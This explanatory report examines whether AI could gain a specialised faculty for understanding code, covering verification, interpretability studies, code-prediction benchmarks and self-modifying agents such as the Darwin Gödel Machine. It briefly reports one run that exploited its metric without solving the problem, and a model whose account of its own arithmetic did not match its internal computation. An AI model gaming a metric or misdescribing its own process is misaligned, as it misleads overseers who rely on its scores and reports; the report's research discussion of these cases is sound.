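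Yudkowsky describes modalities as imperfect, fault-tolerant processes, which is hard to reconcile with his later suggestion that an AI might easily write bug-free code. On his account, the AI could use perception to spot where bugs were likely. To be sure there were none, it would also need careful step-by-step reasoning, which he assigns to a separate level of the mind, deliberation.

### What no procedure can decide

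Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, also sets a mathematical limit on analysing code. It concerns properties of what a program computes, not how it is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether it has the property.

For example, no checker can always tell whether a program computes the Fibonacci function. Given any program P and an input for it, one can build a new program that runs P on that input, discards the result, and then computes the Fibonacci number the user asked for. The new program computes the Fibonacci function if P eventually stops, and never gives an answer if P runs for ever. A checker that worked on every program would therefore reveal whether P stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for all programs.

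The theorem assumes unlimited memory. A real computer has finitely many states, so in principle one could check them all, but even a kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² states.

I think most computer scientists would agree that this only slightly weakens premise 2, because the theorem rules out only a checker that answers correctly for every program. A checker that sometimes answers "don't know" can be right whenever it does answer, and one that succeeds on most programs people actually write would be extremely useful.

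Unlike a checker, an author can also choose to write only programs that she knows how to verify.

The theorem also applies to any mind whose reasoning a computer could imitate, which presumably includes ours, so a faculty for understanding code could be imperfect and still be better than the human one. Yudkowsky did not want a universal analyser, because he thought a modality that handled every possible program equally well would probably be extracting the wrong information. Human vision is also specialised. Beyond the first layer of the retina, it works only on the orderly scenes people actually encounter, not on random pixels.

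### What it costs people to prove a program correct

"Bug-free" has no meaning until someone says what the program is for. The Fibonacci loop that fails at the 47th number is correct if its specification covers only the first 40. Specifications can also be wrong. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The specification should also have required the output to contain the same items as the input.

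People can already write a program and prove that it meets a given specification. The best-known example is seL4, a small kernel. A kernel is the core of an operating system and controls which programs can use which parts of memory. In 2009 a team at NICTA, an Australian research centre, completed a proof that seL4's roughly 8,700 lines of C code do what its formal specification says. The proof was about 200,000 lines long, and a computer checked every step. It assumed that the hardware, the compiler and a few hundred lines of lower-level code worked correctly.

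Designing and writing the kernel took about 2.2 person-years. Proving it correct took about 20, of which about 11 went on seL4 itself and the rest on tools and methods that the team could reuse. Even without the reusable part, the proof took about five times as much work as the kernel.

Code can only be "without bugs" in the sense that it has been proved to meet its specification, and people can write such code without a codic cortex. They usually don't try, because testing a program and repairing it later takes much less work. The most defensible reading of the Arbital example seems to be that a codic cortex would make proving code correct nearly as easy as writing it, which would remove that reason for not trying. A programmer with this faculty would still need to choose the right specification.

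### The Foresight reply

The most direct criticism of the proposal is *Singularity and the codic cortex*, an unsigned blog post published in late 2009 by the Foresight Institute, a non-profit organisation that promotes nanotechnology and other new technologies. J. Storrs Hall probably wrote it, because the author of a neighbouring post on the blog refers to Hall's book *Beyond AI* as his own.

The post opens with a joke about a programmer who produced thousands of working lines of code a day until he learned about loops, which let him tell the computer to repeat an instruction instead of typing it out each time. The post argues that boredom is useful because a mind that could never get bored would keep doing by hand what it ought to automate. It therefore questions whether immunity to boredom would be the advantage that Yudkowsky's supporters expect.

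He then argues that people already improve their own programming ability exponentially. He punched his first 10,000 lines of code into paper cards, and a few lines in a modern language now do what once took a whole box of cards. People achieved this by inventing languages and ideas, without rearranging their brains, and he has seen no argument that this should be less effective than rearranging them.

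His main objection is that the hard part of programming is designing new concepts and representations, and understanding whatever the program has to simulate or analyse. He accepts that much of the low-level work is bookkeeping, which computers do far faster than people. Until the early 1980s, a branch of AI called automatic programming tried to build systems that would write programs from the specifications a human developer gets. One of his mentors, who had worked on the last such project, believed that it failed because understanding the specifications required solving the whole problem of AI. Hall reports a similar diagnosis from Lou Steinberg, who held that understanding a specification much simpler than the program itself takes arbitrary knowledge of the real world. If programming draws on everything a mind knows, it seems improbable that one organ could be much better at programming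 than the whole mind is at everything else.

The Foresight Institute post assumes that people will work out how programming works before they build an AI that can program. Developers have since trained language models that write programs from requests in ordinary English, without having any such theory. But these models learned from an enormous range of text as well as code, so their success does not show that skill at programming can develop without broad knowledge.

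The argument from human progress also proves less than it appears to. Better languages helped people without changing their brains, but often by taking over work that people did badly, such as keeping track of memory addresses. That suggests a better-suited algorithm could improve on how people did this work. It doesn't show that the algorithm had to be part of anyone's mind, since a compiler did the job from outside.

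### Bookkeeping and concepts

Yudkowsky also says that the faculty would not turn goals into designs, so both sides accept that something else has to supply the concepts. They disagree about how much of the difficulty is in perceiving the code.

The division between the codic cortex and other modules becomes awkward for some problems, such as scheduling. In *Codic Cortex*, a post to another mailing list, Schoon (2001) imagines assigning teachers to classrooms when each teacher has a particular timetable. Problems like this can be equivalent to colouring a graph in which each dot is a lesson, a line joins two lessons that share a teacher or a room, and each colour stands for an hour of the week. If no two joined dots have the same colour, no teacher or room is double-booked. Schoon asks whether the codic cortex or some other module would notice this equivalence, and says he is most interested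 in whichever module does.

Once someone has drawn the graph, the rest is code and mathematics. But drawing it requires knowing that a teacher can't teach two classes at once and that her age doesn't affect the timetable, and those facts can't be learned by studying code.

But the conceptual part of programming, as the Foresight post describes it, includes both understanding schools, which requires knowledge of the world, and inventing representations and invariants, which often does not. The invariant in the Fibonacci loop, for example, is a fact about the loop. Much of the work in the seL4 proof went into finding and proving invariants of the kernel, which is difficult and creative but concerns the program itself. A faculty for code could therefore do much more than bookkeeping without any knowledge of teachers or classrooms. Neither Yudkowsky nor his critic establishes whether an algorithm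 for finding such invariants could work as quickly and broadly as vision does. Neural networks trained to predict what programs will do offer one way to investigate this.

A faculty for understanding code could, on its own, speed up programming only so far, because the rest of the work would still take time. If a programmer spends a fraction *p* of her time understanding code, and the faculty reduced that time to nothing, she would work 1/(1 − *p*) times as fast. That is twice as fast if *p* is one half, and ten times as fast if it is nine tenths. The fraction must vary a lot between, say, a kernel and a school's timetabling system, so an AI with this faculty might far surpass people at working on the first and still need their help with the second.

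A self-modifying AI is an unusual case because the thing it has to understand is itself a program. It could use knowledge of code alone to make its own code run faster with the same results. To improve how it thinks, it would also need to know which changes would help, and it could not learn that even from a perfect view of its own code.

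## Algorithms that neural networks have learned and people do not use

Premise 2 is only that algorithms better suited to programming are possible, and ordinary training may already have produced some. Nobody chooses the algorithm that a trained neural network's weights carry out, and usually nobody knows what it is. *Mechanistic interpretability* is the attempt to work it out from the weights and the network's internal activity. The best-understood example is an algorithm for a kind of arithmetic.

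### Adding numbers by turning a hand

In *modular addition*, the count starts again from zero at a fixed number, as it does on a clock at twelve. Five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock, because 9 + 5 = 14 and 14 − 12 = 2. Most people add first and then subtract 12 if the total is too large.

The hour hand's angle also gives the answer. The hand turns 30 degrees an hour, so nine o'clock is at 270 degrees and five more hours add 150. The total is 420 degrees, a full turn plus 60, which puts the hand at two.

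This method never has to check whether the total has passed twelve, and it needs only multiplication and addition. Each angle becomes two numbers, its cosine (how high the tip of the hand is) and its sine (how far the tip is to the right). Two identities from school trigonometry then combine them:

cos(*a* + *b*) = cos *a* cos *b* − sin *a* sin *b*

sin(*a* + *b*) = sin *a* cos *b* + cos *a* sin *b*

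At 270 degrees the cosine is 0 and the sine is −1. At 150 degrees they are −0.87 and 0.5. The identities give a cosine of 0.5 and a sine of 0.87, the position of the hand's tip at two o'clock.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, found that a small network had learned to add by treating numbers as angles around a circle. The network was a one-layer transformer, a small version of the networks behind current language models. They trained it to add numbers modulo 113, so that 100 + 50 gives 37, using the answers to 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs, with nothing in the data about circles or angles. It eventually got nearly all the other pairs right too.

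To choose an answer, the network in effect scores every candidate by the cosine of the angle between it and the sum, so the score is highest when the two coincide. A single hand would separate the candidates poorly, because 113 numbers around one circle are only about 3.2 degrees apart, and the right answer would beat its neighbours by less than 0.002. The network therefore uses five hands, which make 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 full turns as the numbers run from 0 to 113. If the five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the numbers on either side of it score about −2.

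### How the researchers confirmed it, and what others revised

A description can fit a network's behaviour without matching what happens inside, so Nanda and colleagues looked for several kinds of evidence. The weights that encode the input numbers formed regular waves at a handful of frequencies. The weights that produce the answer depended almost entirely on ten directions in the network's activity, a sine and a cosine for each of five frequencies. Of the 512 neurons in between, 433 each mostly followed a single frequency.

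The most convincing tests removed parts of the computation. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the network's scores made its predictions much worse, while deleting everything except the five cut the measured error by 70 per cent. Removing the ten directions from the neurons' activity made the network do worse than if it had treated all 113 answers as equally likely.

Nanda and colleagues also tracked how the method developed. For about the first 1,400 passes through the training data, the network mostly memorised the answers it had seen. Over the next 8,000 passes it built the circular method, but its answers to new sums remained poor. They improved suddenly only after that, as the training procedure's penalty on large weights removed the memorised solution. Without this penalty or something like it, the network never learned to handle new sums.

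*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extended the account to other mathematical operations of the same family. But *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers found a different mechanism in networks trained to combine rearrangements of a list. Even for modular addition, some networks averaged the two positions on the circle, a method called the "pizza", instead of adding the angles, which is called the "clock". One network can contain both.

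McCracken and colleagues argue that all these networks follow one more abstract strategy, an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The theorem can identify a number from several partial clues, its remainders. If a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and of 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Since 113 is prime, it has no smaller divisors to use in this way. Each hand instead gives a vaguer clue by picking out numbers that lie close together on its own circle, and only the right answer fits all the clues well. The number of hands a network needs would then grow only with the logarithm of the modulus, and the researchers' measurements agree with this.

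Whether two networks use "the same algorithm" depends on how abstractly one describes it, and Hanson made this complaint about Yudkowsky's categories. At any of these levels, though, the method differs from adding and then subtracting 113.

The method also appears outside this experiment. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) describes an image-generating network that learned modular addition from pictures and also relied on periodic features and trigonometric identities. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) examined how three mid-sized language models do ordinary addition. They found that the models represent numbers along a helix, the shape of a spring, and argue that the models add with a version of the clock method.

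The circular method is a specialised cognitive algorithm by the definition in this report's first section. It exploits the way these numbers wrap around, it is part of the network's own machinery, and the network acquired it without deliberately modifying itself. This is good evidence that training can produce such algorithms and that they can be unlike ours, but weaker evidence that they are better. A pocket calculator can do the same sum with one addition and one subtraction. The circular method suits a network because networks are built to multiply and add long lists of numbers. Yudkowsky's argument requires an algorithm that suits the task of programming, and an algorithm can suit the machine that runs it without suiting the task any better than ours do.

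### Rough size and last digit

The AI company Anthropic looked for similar procedures in one of its own language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Part of its 2025 study *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* examines how the model adds 36 and 59. The researchers broke the model's activity into *features*, patterns that they could match with a meaning, and traced which features influenced which others.

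Researchers found that the model adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths. One path works with approximate sizes, adding "something near 36" to "something near 60" to get a total near 92. The other deals only with the last digits. A feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 activates a feature for totals that end in 5. Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so the rough total is enough to identify the answer if it is off by less than five. The only number ending in 5 that is that close to 92 is 95.

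When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, its answer described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. The same features were active in that longer conversation as before, with no sign of carrying. According to the study, the model learns to add and to explain in different ways. Training rewards it for right answers, whatever procedure produces them, and it learns to explain by imitating explanations that people write.

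People use parts of this method too. Many of us have memorised that 6 + 9 ends in 5, and a shopper may estimate a total before working it out. Doing both at once and combining the results without carrying seems unusual. The helix could be compatible with these two paths, since position along it gives a rough size and position around it could give a last digit, but the two studies examined different models.

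The last-digit feature is also surprisingly general. It was active on a table of astronomical measurements, where a period that began at minute 6 and lasted about 39 minutes should end at minute 45. It was also active on a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model could work out the year of publication from the volume number and the year the journal was founded. Swapping the feature for one that adds 9 and 9 changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998, so the feature was helping to produce the answer. Yudkowsky's analogy with the heart suggests that a specialised part might be useful for many different tasks in this way.

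The diagrams in the Transformer Circuits Thread study leave out a lot, and in some of its other experiments the researchers had to push features to unnaturally high levels to get an effect. The evidence that the model uses two paths to add numbers is still fairly strong, because the swap had the predicted result.

### A model that predicts what programs do

Language models usually learn about code by predicting the next piece of a program's text. In September 2025, a team at Meta released Code World Model, which also learned from records of programs running. According to *CWM* (2025), the team believes that mastering code requires understanding what it does when it runs, as well as what it looks like.

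The researchers ran more than 120 million Python functions and recorded the local variables before and after each line. They trained the model, which has 32 billion weights, to predict these records. Given a program and a starting point, it writes out the variables, the next line to run, the variables after that line, and so on until the program ends. It scored 94.3 per cent on CRUXEval, a test of predicting the output of short Python functions.

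Code World Model is impressive, but it is an odd candidate for a codic cortex because it writes out every step, as a computer or a person working by hand would. Yudkowsky wanted a mind that perceived the program's structure and so did not need to follow each step. The difference matters for long computations. The recursive Fibonacci program makes nearly 2.7 million calls to find the 30th number, and Code World Model could not write out that run in full because it can hold only about 131,000 tokens, or fragments of text, at a time. A mind that recognised the program as Fibonacci would need only the rule for the sequence.

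*Debugging code world models* (2026) found that many of the model's failures occurred when the record outgrew its token budget, even though the model had followed the individual steps correctly. Other failures involved text values, such as removing spaces from the end of a word, where splitting the text into tokens may hide the individual characters. In real software, some changes cannot be worked out from the code. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026) gives the example of a branch that depends on a random number or an outside service's reply. A model then has to track several possible states and how likely each one is.

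Meta's team hopes to build a "neural debugger" that is closer to perception. It would jump straight to a later line of a program, work out which inputs lead to a given state, or learn abstract descriptions of program states that could help with verification. The model's scores for predicting outputs do not show that it already does any of this.

### What models represent about a program

Sceptics doubt that language models follow a program's execution at all. *Thinking Machines* (2025) accepts that the models keep a useful notion of a program's state, but attributes it to statistical regularities in the code they were trained on, not to a real internal simulation. Researchers often test such claims with a *probe*, a simple classifier that predicts some fact from the model's internal activity. The brain researchers discussed two sections earlier used the same idea to tell loops from conditionals.

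Vasson, Ognev and colleagues (2026), in *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?*, used probes to look for the role each variable plays in a program, such as counting steps, accumulating a total or keeping the best value found so far. Psychologists of programming had defined eleven such roles long before language models existed. Across five models, the probes scored 0.90 when averaged over the roles, on a measure where guessing gives 0.50. Giving the variable a neutral name reduced their accuracy only slightly, so the models were not just relying on names such as "max" or "total".

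The probes did less well when the researchers edited programs so that a variable no longer played its original role. For example, if a line replaces the stored value only when the new one is smaller, removing that condition makes the variable hold the latest value instead of the smallest. When given an original and an edited program together, the probes identified the original 81 to 88 per cent of the time. But when given the edited programs one at a time, they still classified the variable under its old role in about 70 per cent of cases. The models seem to represent both what a variable does and what usually happens in similar-looking code.

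A probe can also find information that the model never uses. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026), a preprint from a small company, reports that probes could often read off the right answer when the model gave a wrong one, but notes that this does not reveal where the model went wrong. A stronger test is to change the model's activity and observe the result. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026) compares this to debugging a program by pausing it on two inputs, copying a variable's value from one run into the other, and checking whether the output changes to match. Vasson and colleagues tried to control the roles by adding to the models' activity while the models wrote code. This often changed the roles but broke the program. When the program still passed its tests, their method had no clear advantage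 over random changes.

In *From Brewing into Resolution*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied pairs of short programs that did the same computation, one with a loop and the other with each step written out. At every layer of the model, they tested whether a probe could read the answer. They also copied the layer's activity into a second run, which contained the question but not the code, to see whether the remaining layers could produce the answer from it. In the model they examined most closely, the answer was readable about eleven layers before the model could use it, a gap of more than a third of the model's depth. The answer became readable at about the same point for the looped and written-out versions, which diverged afterwards. The model apparently finds the answer and uses it in separate stages, and the form of the code affects the second stage.

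### Rewriting a program without changing what it does

A model that perceives what code does should give the same answer after the variables are renamed or a "for" loop is replaced with an equivalent "while" loop. Similarly, people see an object as the same colour at noon and at sunset. Several groups have tested whether models' answers stay the same after such changes to code.

Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026), in *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, took the CRUXEval programs and replaced their names with common but irrelevant ones, or made changes such as swapping the order of operands and inserting code that never runs. The models then predicted the outputs. These are some of the results, as percentages of correct answers:

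| Model | Original programs | Changed structure | Changed names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 99.2 | 76.4 | 75.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.2 | 95.8 | 98.4 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 97.2 | 87.9 | 93.9 |
| DeepSeek R1 distilled, 8B | 66.1 | 61.7 | 61.3 |

GPT-5.2's fall is weaker evidence that it lacks a sense for code than it looks. When Spiess and colleagues tried a longer prompt that told the models to keep track of types and errors, GPT-5.2 got only 76 per cent right even on the benchmark's original programs and inputs, about the same as on the altered ones. Part of that drop came from predicting errors that did not occur. Still, almost any departure from the published test reduced its score to between 76 and 80 per cent, which would make sense if the model had memorised many of the published answers. The researchers also used default settings and a prompt that asked for only the answer, so the model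 may have done little reasoning first.

Gemini 3 Pro, by contrast, was right on all the tested inputs for 97 per cent of the programs, compared with 56 per cent for GPT-5.2. On short functions, at least, Gemini's answers depended very little on how the code was written. Both models date from late 2025, so newer ones may do better.

Judging whether two programs are equivalent is closer to what Yudkowsky meant by two orientations of one object. Laneve, Spanò and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Code Understanding in LLMs*, found that language models misjudged this in about 41 per cent of cases, or 29 per cent when given some simple context. The programs differed by changes that compilers routinely make, such as constant folding, which replaces an expression like 2 × 3 with 6. *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?* (2025) reports that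 models sometimes reached correct predictions through faulty reasoning.

Models' errors on altered code may not mean that they don't understand code, because people also do worse on it. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (Le, Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) compared several small models with 50 computer science students who had predicted the outputs of the same short functions. The students were right 40 per cent of the time on the original code and 31 per cent when it had both uninformative names and a scrambled order of execution. The best model fell from 64 to 56 per cent. Misleading names lowered the model's score more, to 52 per cent, but lowered the students' only to 38. The most experienced students did better with misleading names, but there were few of them, so this may be chance.

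Sensitivity to names is therefore compatible with some understanding. In ordinary code, a variable called "total" usually holds a total, so its name is good evidence of what it contains. Human vision also relies on such regularities, and illusions exploit them. But the failures are evidence against a faculty reliable enough to produce the bug-free code of the Arbital example, because an AI that misreads a function when someone renames a variable could hardly be trusted to see that the function has no bugs.

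### Algorithms, resources or practice

The best model in Le and colleagues' comparison outscored the students by more than 20 percentage points on the original code. It may have had a better procedure for reading programs, used a similar procedure with more speed and memory, or had more practice, since it had read far more code than any student. The same three explanations could apply whenever an AI programs better than people, and only a better procedure would directly support premise 2.

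Speed and memory are the easiest explanations to test, because researchers can change both. They could limit how much working a model may write out and give people unlimited time and paper. If the model then did no better than people, speed and memory would explain its advantage. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that tries out large numbers of program variants, could beat people largely through speed and memory.

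A better test is to make the problems larger and see how quickly the work grows. With the bill, adding fees soon leaves too many routes for even a very fast machine to check, while checking the fees themselves stays easy. If people's effort rose steeply on some class of programs while a model's rose gently, faster hardware could not fully explain the difference.

The evidence on whether models work through programs the way people do is mixed. Spiess and colleagues found that accuracy across their models fell from 59 per cent on program runs with at most one decision to 34 per cent on those with more than 27, as one would expect if the models were working through the steps. Gemini 3 Pro did not show this decline, and the researchers leave the reason to future work. Le and colleagues found that models trained to write out their reasoning tended to struggle on the same tasks as people. This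 hints that they use similar procedures, although some programs may be hard for any reader.

To test whether an advantage comes from practice, researchers need programs unlike those in the training data, perhaps in a newly invented language that people and models learn from the same manual. If the advantage came from familiar patterns, it should shrink on such programs. *Can LLMs Deobfuscate Binary Code?* (2026) hints at this. A model trained specially to untangle disguised programs did best when the disguise was light, but general reasoning models held up better when it was heavy.

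However, practice may be how a model acquires a better algorithm. The modular addition network began by memorising, and further training on the same sums gave it a general method. Showing that a skill came from practice therefore does not show which procedure the model learned, or whether people with the same amount of practice would arrive at it too. Even if they would not, they might be able to learn it once someone explained it, as chess grandmasters did with some concepts that researchers extracted from AlphaZero. In that case the AI would have had knowledge that people lacked, but not a faculty that human brains cannot acquire.

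The most direct evidence for a different algorithm would be a description of its steps, tested by removing or replacing parts and predicting the result. Nanda and colleagues did this for a single operation in a one-layer network, and even that took a great deal of manual work. For code, researchers have so far identified what some variables do and the layers at which an answer becomes usable. They would still need to show how a model works out what a program does from its text, and then find a class of programs on which the model's method beats the best method people can learn.

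## How a system could give itself a new algorithm, and what has been achieved

Training formed the new algorithm in the weights of the small network that learned modular addition. People picked the training data and the learning rule, and the network did not choose the algorithm. Premise 3 of Yudkowsky's argument is that a self-modifying system could find better algorithms and install them in itself. To do that, the system needs a way to change the part of itself where the algorithm would run, and a way to tell good changes from bad ones, because a careless change to a working program usually breaks it.

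### What a system can change about itself

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, a survey (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026), counts a change to an AI agent as self-improvement only if the change lasts and comes from the agent's own activity. A model that picks up a pattern from examples in a conversation does not qualify, because it loses the pattern when the conversation ends. Ordinary training on text that people have collected has lasting effects, but the model plays no part in choosing the text. Reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things and training strengthens whatever earned a reward, falls in between. The system's own attempts supply the data, but people usually write the learning rule, which stays the same throughout training.

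The easiest thing for an agent to change is the text it gives itself. It might save a note in its memory to check every loop it reads for a condition that holds in each iteration. This procedure could make it better at programming, but the model would follow it much as a person follows a rule for mental arithmetic, one step at a time and with machinery that serves other purposes. People also give themselves procedures this way when they write a checklist.

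Changing the scaffold's code goes further, because code can specify any procedure a computer can carry out. An agent could write an analyser that finds missing pointer checks, and have the scaffold run it on every file before the model reads the file. As with the person and her calculator, whether the analyser is a tool or a cognitive algorithm depends on which system one means. It is a tool for the model, which only reads its reports, but it is part of the agent as a whole. Yudkowsky's test was whether an analysis supplies a mind with material for concepts. A warning about a missing check on line 40 supplies a little, though far less than the visual cortex supplies about a scene.

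A new algorithm in the weights would be part of how the model itself thinks, but it is hard to put one there. An agent can read its scaffold like any other program, whereas nobody knows how to write a procedure for finding invariants directly into the weights of a large network. In practice, a language model can change its weights only indirectly, by influencing what it trains on and how.

The learning rule affects which algorithms training will find. The modular addition network needed a penalty on large weights to get past memorising. A system that discovered this penalty and added it to its own training would have indirectly given itself the circular method. Ren and colleagues also describe small networks that learn to adjust some of their own weights as they run, and so learn part of how they learn. Work on such networks goes back to Jürgen Schmidhuber in 1993.

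Finally, a system might change its architecture, the arrangement of layers and connections that limits what a network can compute before it produces an answer. Adding a module for code would be the closest equivalent to growing a new area of cortex. Programs have searched for better architectures for years, but they usually design a separate network, which someone then has to train.

Most self-modifying agents change only their scaffold, partly because this is faster than retraining a model and easier to undo. But the oldest rigorous design is not limited to the scaffold.

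### A machine that proves its changes are good

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that rewrites any part of its own code as soon as it has proved that the rewrite is useful. Schmidhuber named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed how formal statements can refer to themselves.

The machine starts with two routines. One deals with the outside world, and need not be very good at it. The other searches for proofs. The machine also contains axioms, or starting assumptions, about its hardware, its initial program, its environment and its *utility*, a number that measures how well it is doing. Typically the utility is the total reward that the machine can expect from now until the end of its life:

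*u* = E[*r*(*t*) + *r*(*t* + 1) + ... + *r*(*T*)]

Here *r*(*t*) is the reward at the present step, *T* is the last step, and E is the expected value, an average over all possible outcomes weighted by their probability.

The proof searcher generates candidate rewrites and tries to prove that making a given rewrite now leads to higher utility than leaving the program as it is. When the searcher finds such a proof, the machine carries out the rewrite, which may replace the proof searcher itself.

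A speed-up is the simplest case. Suppose the machine has a billion steps left and will spend half of them on one subroutine. A rewrite that doubles the subroutine's speed takes a million steps to install. The work that needed a billion steps would then need 750 million, saving 250 million. The machine does not have to calculate how much reward the extra time will bring, as long as it can prove that more time is better.

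Schmidhuber proves that the machine will not miss a larger improvement by adopting the first small one it finds. The theorem that justifies a rewrite compares it with leaving the program as it is, which includes continuing to search for better rewrites. This guarantee depends on the axioms being correct.

The machine will also never make some good changes, because it cannot prove that they are good. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and this limit applies even to a machine with unlimited computing power.

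Time is a more practical obstacle. The initial searcher divides its time among all possible proof-finding programs and gives more to short ones. If there are ten kinds of instruction, a program twenty instructions long gets about one part in 10²⁰ of the time. Even if that program needed only a second to find the proof, the search could take around three trillion years to give it that second. Schmidhuber's answer is that the machine can improve its searcher, but it has to find the first improvement with the slow original.

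It is also hard to see where the axioms would come from. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) points out that a seemingly helpful change, such as adding a new testing tool, can confuse a programming agent if the tool suits a different setup. To prove the tool useful, a Gödel machine would need axioms that implied how a particular language model would react to it on tasks that nobody had set yet. The team that verified the seL4 kernel had an exact specification to work from, but nobody can write a comparable specification for doing better at unknown future tasks.

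Schmidhuber's design makes it plausible that a program could coherently replace its own way of thinking, including the part that decides on replacements. It gives no reason to expect that the program would find a specialised ability to work with code. The guarantee covers only the rewrites the machine makes, so a machine that never made any would also satisfy it. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a feasible version remained elusive until powerful agents built on language models arrived, and the builders of those agents dropped the requirement for proof.

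### Testing instead of proving

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Zhang and colleagues built, edits the code of a programming agent and then tests the result. Its first agent consisted of a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and two tools. One tool ran commands, and the other could view or replace whole files. The system keeps an *archive* of the working agents it has produced, and each round adds at most one:

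1. The system picks a parent from the archive. Agents with high scores are more likely to be chosen and agents with many offspring less likely, but every agent has some chance.
2. The parent's language model goes through the logs of its earlier tests and proposes a feature to add.
3. The parent receives the proposal as a programming task and writes the feature into its own code, which produces a child.
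4. The child attempts ten benchmark tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the most promising agents attempt another 140.
5. The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code. Otherwise the system discards it.

The archive protects the search from dead ends. In the main run, the line of agents that led to the eventual winner twice included an agent that scored worse than its parent. A system that kept only the best agent so far would have abandoned that line.

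Zhang and colleagues ran 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, which uses problems from real Python projects, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the tasks, compared with 20 per cent for the first agent. On the full Polyglot benchmark, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The rise was larger, from 14 to 38 per cent, on the 50 Polyglot tasks that the system had used to compare agents. Some gap is normal, because an agent that wins on a small set of tasks has usually been a little lucky.

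Two control runs help to explain the gains. In one, the original agent, rather than its descendants, made all the edits. Scores improved at first but soon levelled off, which suggests that the later agents in the full system were better editors. This is a modest form of recursive self-improvement. In the other, the system had no archive and always edited its latest working version. It also did worse than the full system, because one bad edit made the next improvement harder.

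A single run of the search on SWE-bench took about two weeks and many paid calls to language models. In a separate experiment on reducing how often the models made things up, one run exploited the metric to raise its score without solving the problem.

The edits were sensible and fairly ordinary, and a human engineer might have made any of them. The system gave its agents a way to view selected lines of a file and to replace specific text. It also had them attempt a task several times, take account of their earlier attempts, and use another call to a language model to choose the best solution. The finished agent performed about as well as the best human-designed, open-source agent that the benchmark's team had checked.

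None of these edits changed how the language model understood code, because its weights were frozen. A transfer test provides the strongest evidence that they mainly let the model use abilities it already had. Zhang and colleagues put a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, into the original scaffold, where it solved 19 per cent of the tasks, no more than its predecessor. In the evolved scaffold it solved 59.5 per cent. The original scaffold had evidently limited the newer model. For example, an agent that can only replace whole files may spoil a repair that it understands.

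Zhang and colleagues say that the same approach could in principle let an agent rewrite the script that trains its language model. They did not try this because training such models takes so much computing power.

### An editor that edits itself

The Darwin Gödel Machine also could not change one part of its scaffold, the human-written step that turns test logs into a proposal for the next feature. This worked fairly well for programming, because editing one's own code is a programming task and practice at one helps with the other. But an agent that got better at writing poetry would not get better at editing itself as a result.

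In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) put the part that does the task and the part that makes the edits into a single program, and let the editing part rewrite itself. On Polyglot, the new system did about as well as the original Darwin Gödel Machine, rising from 8.4 per cent to a median of 26.7 per cent over five runs. It was more useful outside programming. When predicting which research papers a conference had accepted, it was right 71 per cent of the time, while the original system had a median score of zero. A version of the original that people had adapted to the task by hand reached 59 per cent, which was not significantly worse than the new system's score.

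In a second task, agents wrote reward functions, the formulas that score a simulated four-legged robot's performance while it learns. The agents practised on making the robot walk forwards and were tested on making it raise its body as high as possible. The new system nearly always found rewards that made the robot jump, while the hand-adapted one often got stuck on rewards that made it stand tall.

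The experiment most relevant to premise 3 tested whether an editor had become better at improving agents in general. Zhang and colleagues took editors that had developed on the papers and the robots, stopped them from changing further, and gave each 50 attempts to build an agent that could grade solutions to olympiad-level mathematics problems. The best agents reached a median accuracy of 63 per cent, while those built by the original editor scored zero. Transferring only the editing part gave 62 per cent, and transferring only the part that did the old tasks gave 10 per cent.

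The zeros make the contrast look larger than it is, because the starting agent scored zero for giving its answers in the wrong format. Some of the improvement therefore came from learning the right format. When Zhang and colleagues let the whole system develop on mathematics from scratch for 200 rounds, it reached 61 per cent. It reached 64 per cent when it started from the experienced editors, but the difference was not significant. The experience saved time, but it may not have raised the highest score the system could reach.

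The experienced editors had learned to keep records. They had written code to track scores across versions and had given themselves a memory for conclusions and plans. According to one entry, a version's paper reviews were accurate but too harsh. According to a later one, the correction had gone too far, and the agent now accepted 94 per cent of papers. These are good research habits. Yudkowsky distinguished in 2008 between the brain's algorithms and the methods people use, and these habits belong with the methods.

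Even here, people had fixed the language models, the tasks, the scoring and, in the main experiments, how parents were chosen. Zhang and colleagues state that their results do not yet establish self-accelerating improvement.

### Learning more from each failure

A self-modifying agent usually has to guess which of its parts caused a failure. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tried to improve that guess. Earlier systems based each edit on one agent's attempt at one task. In the new system, an agent could also compare its attempts at two tasks, or its attempt with that of an agent from another branch of the family tree.

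Their simplified model shows why this might help. An agent has *L* parts, of which *d* are faulty, and it solves a task only if all *k* parts that the task uses are sound. If each part is drawn independently, the chance of success is

((*L* − *d*)/*L*)^*k*

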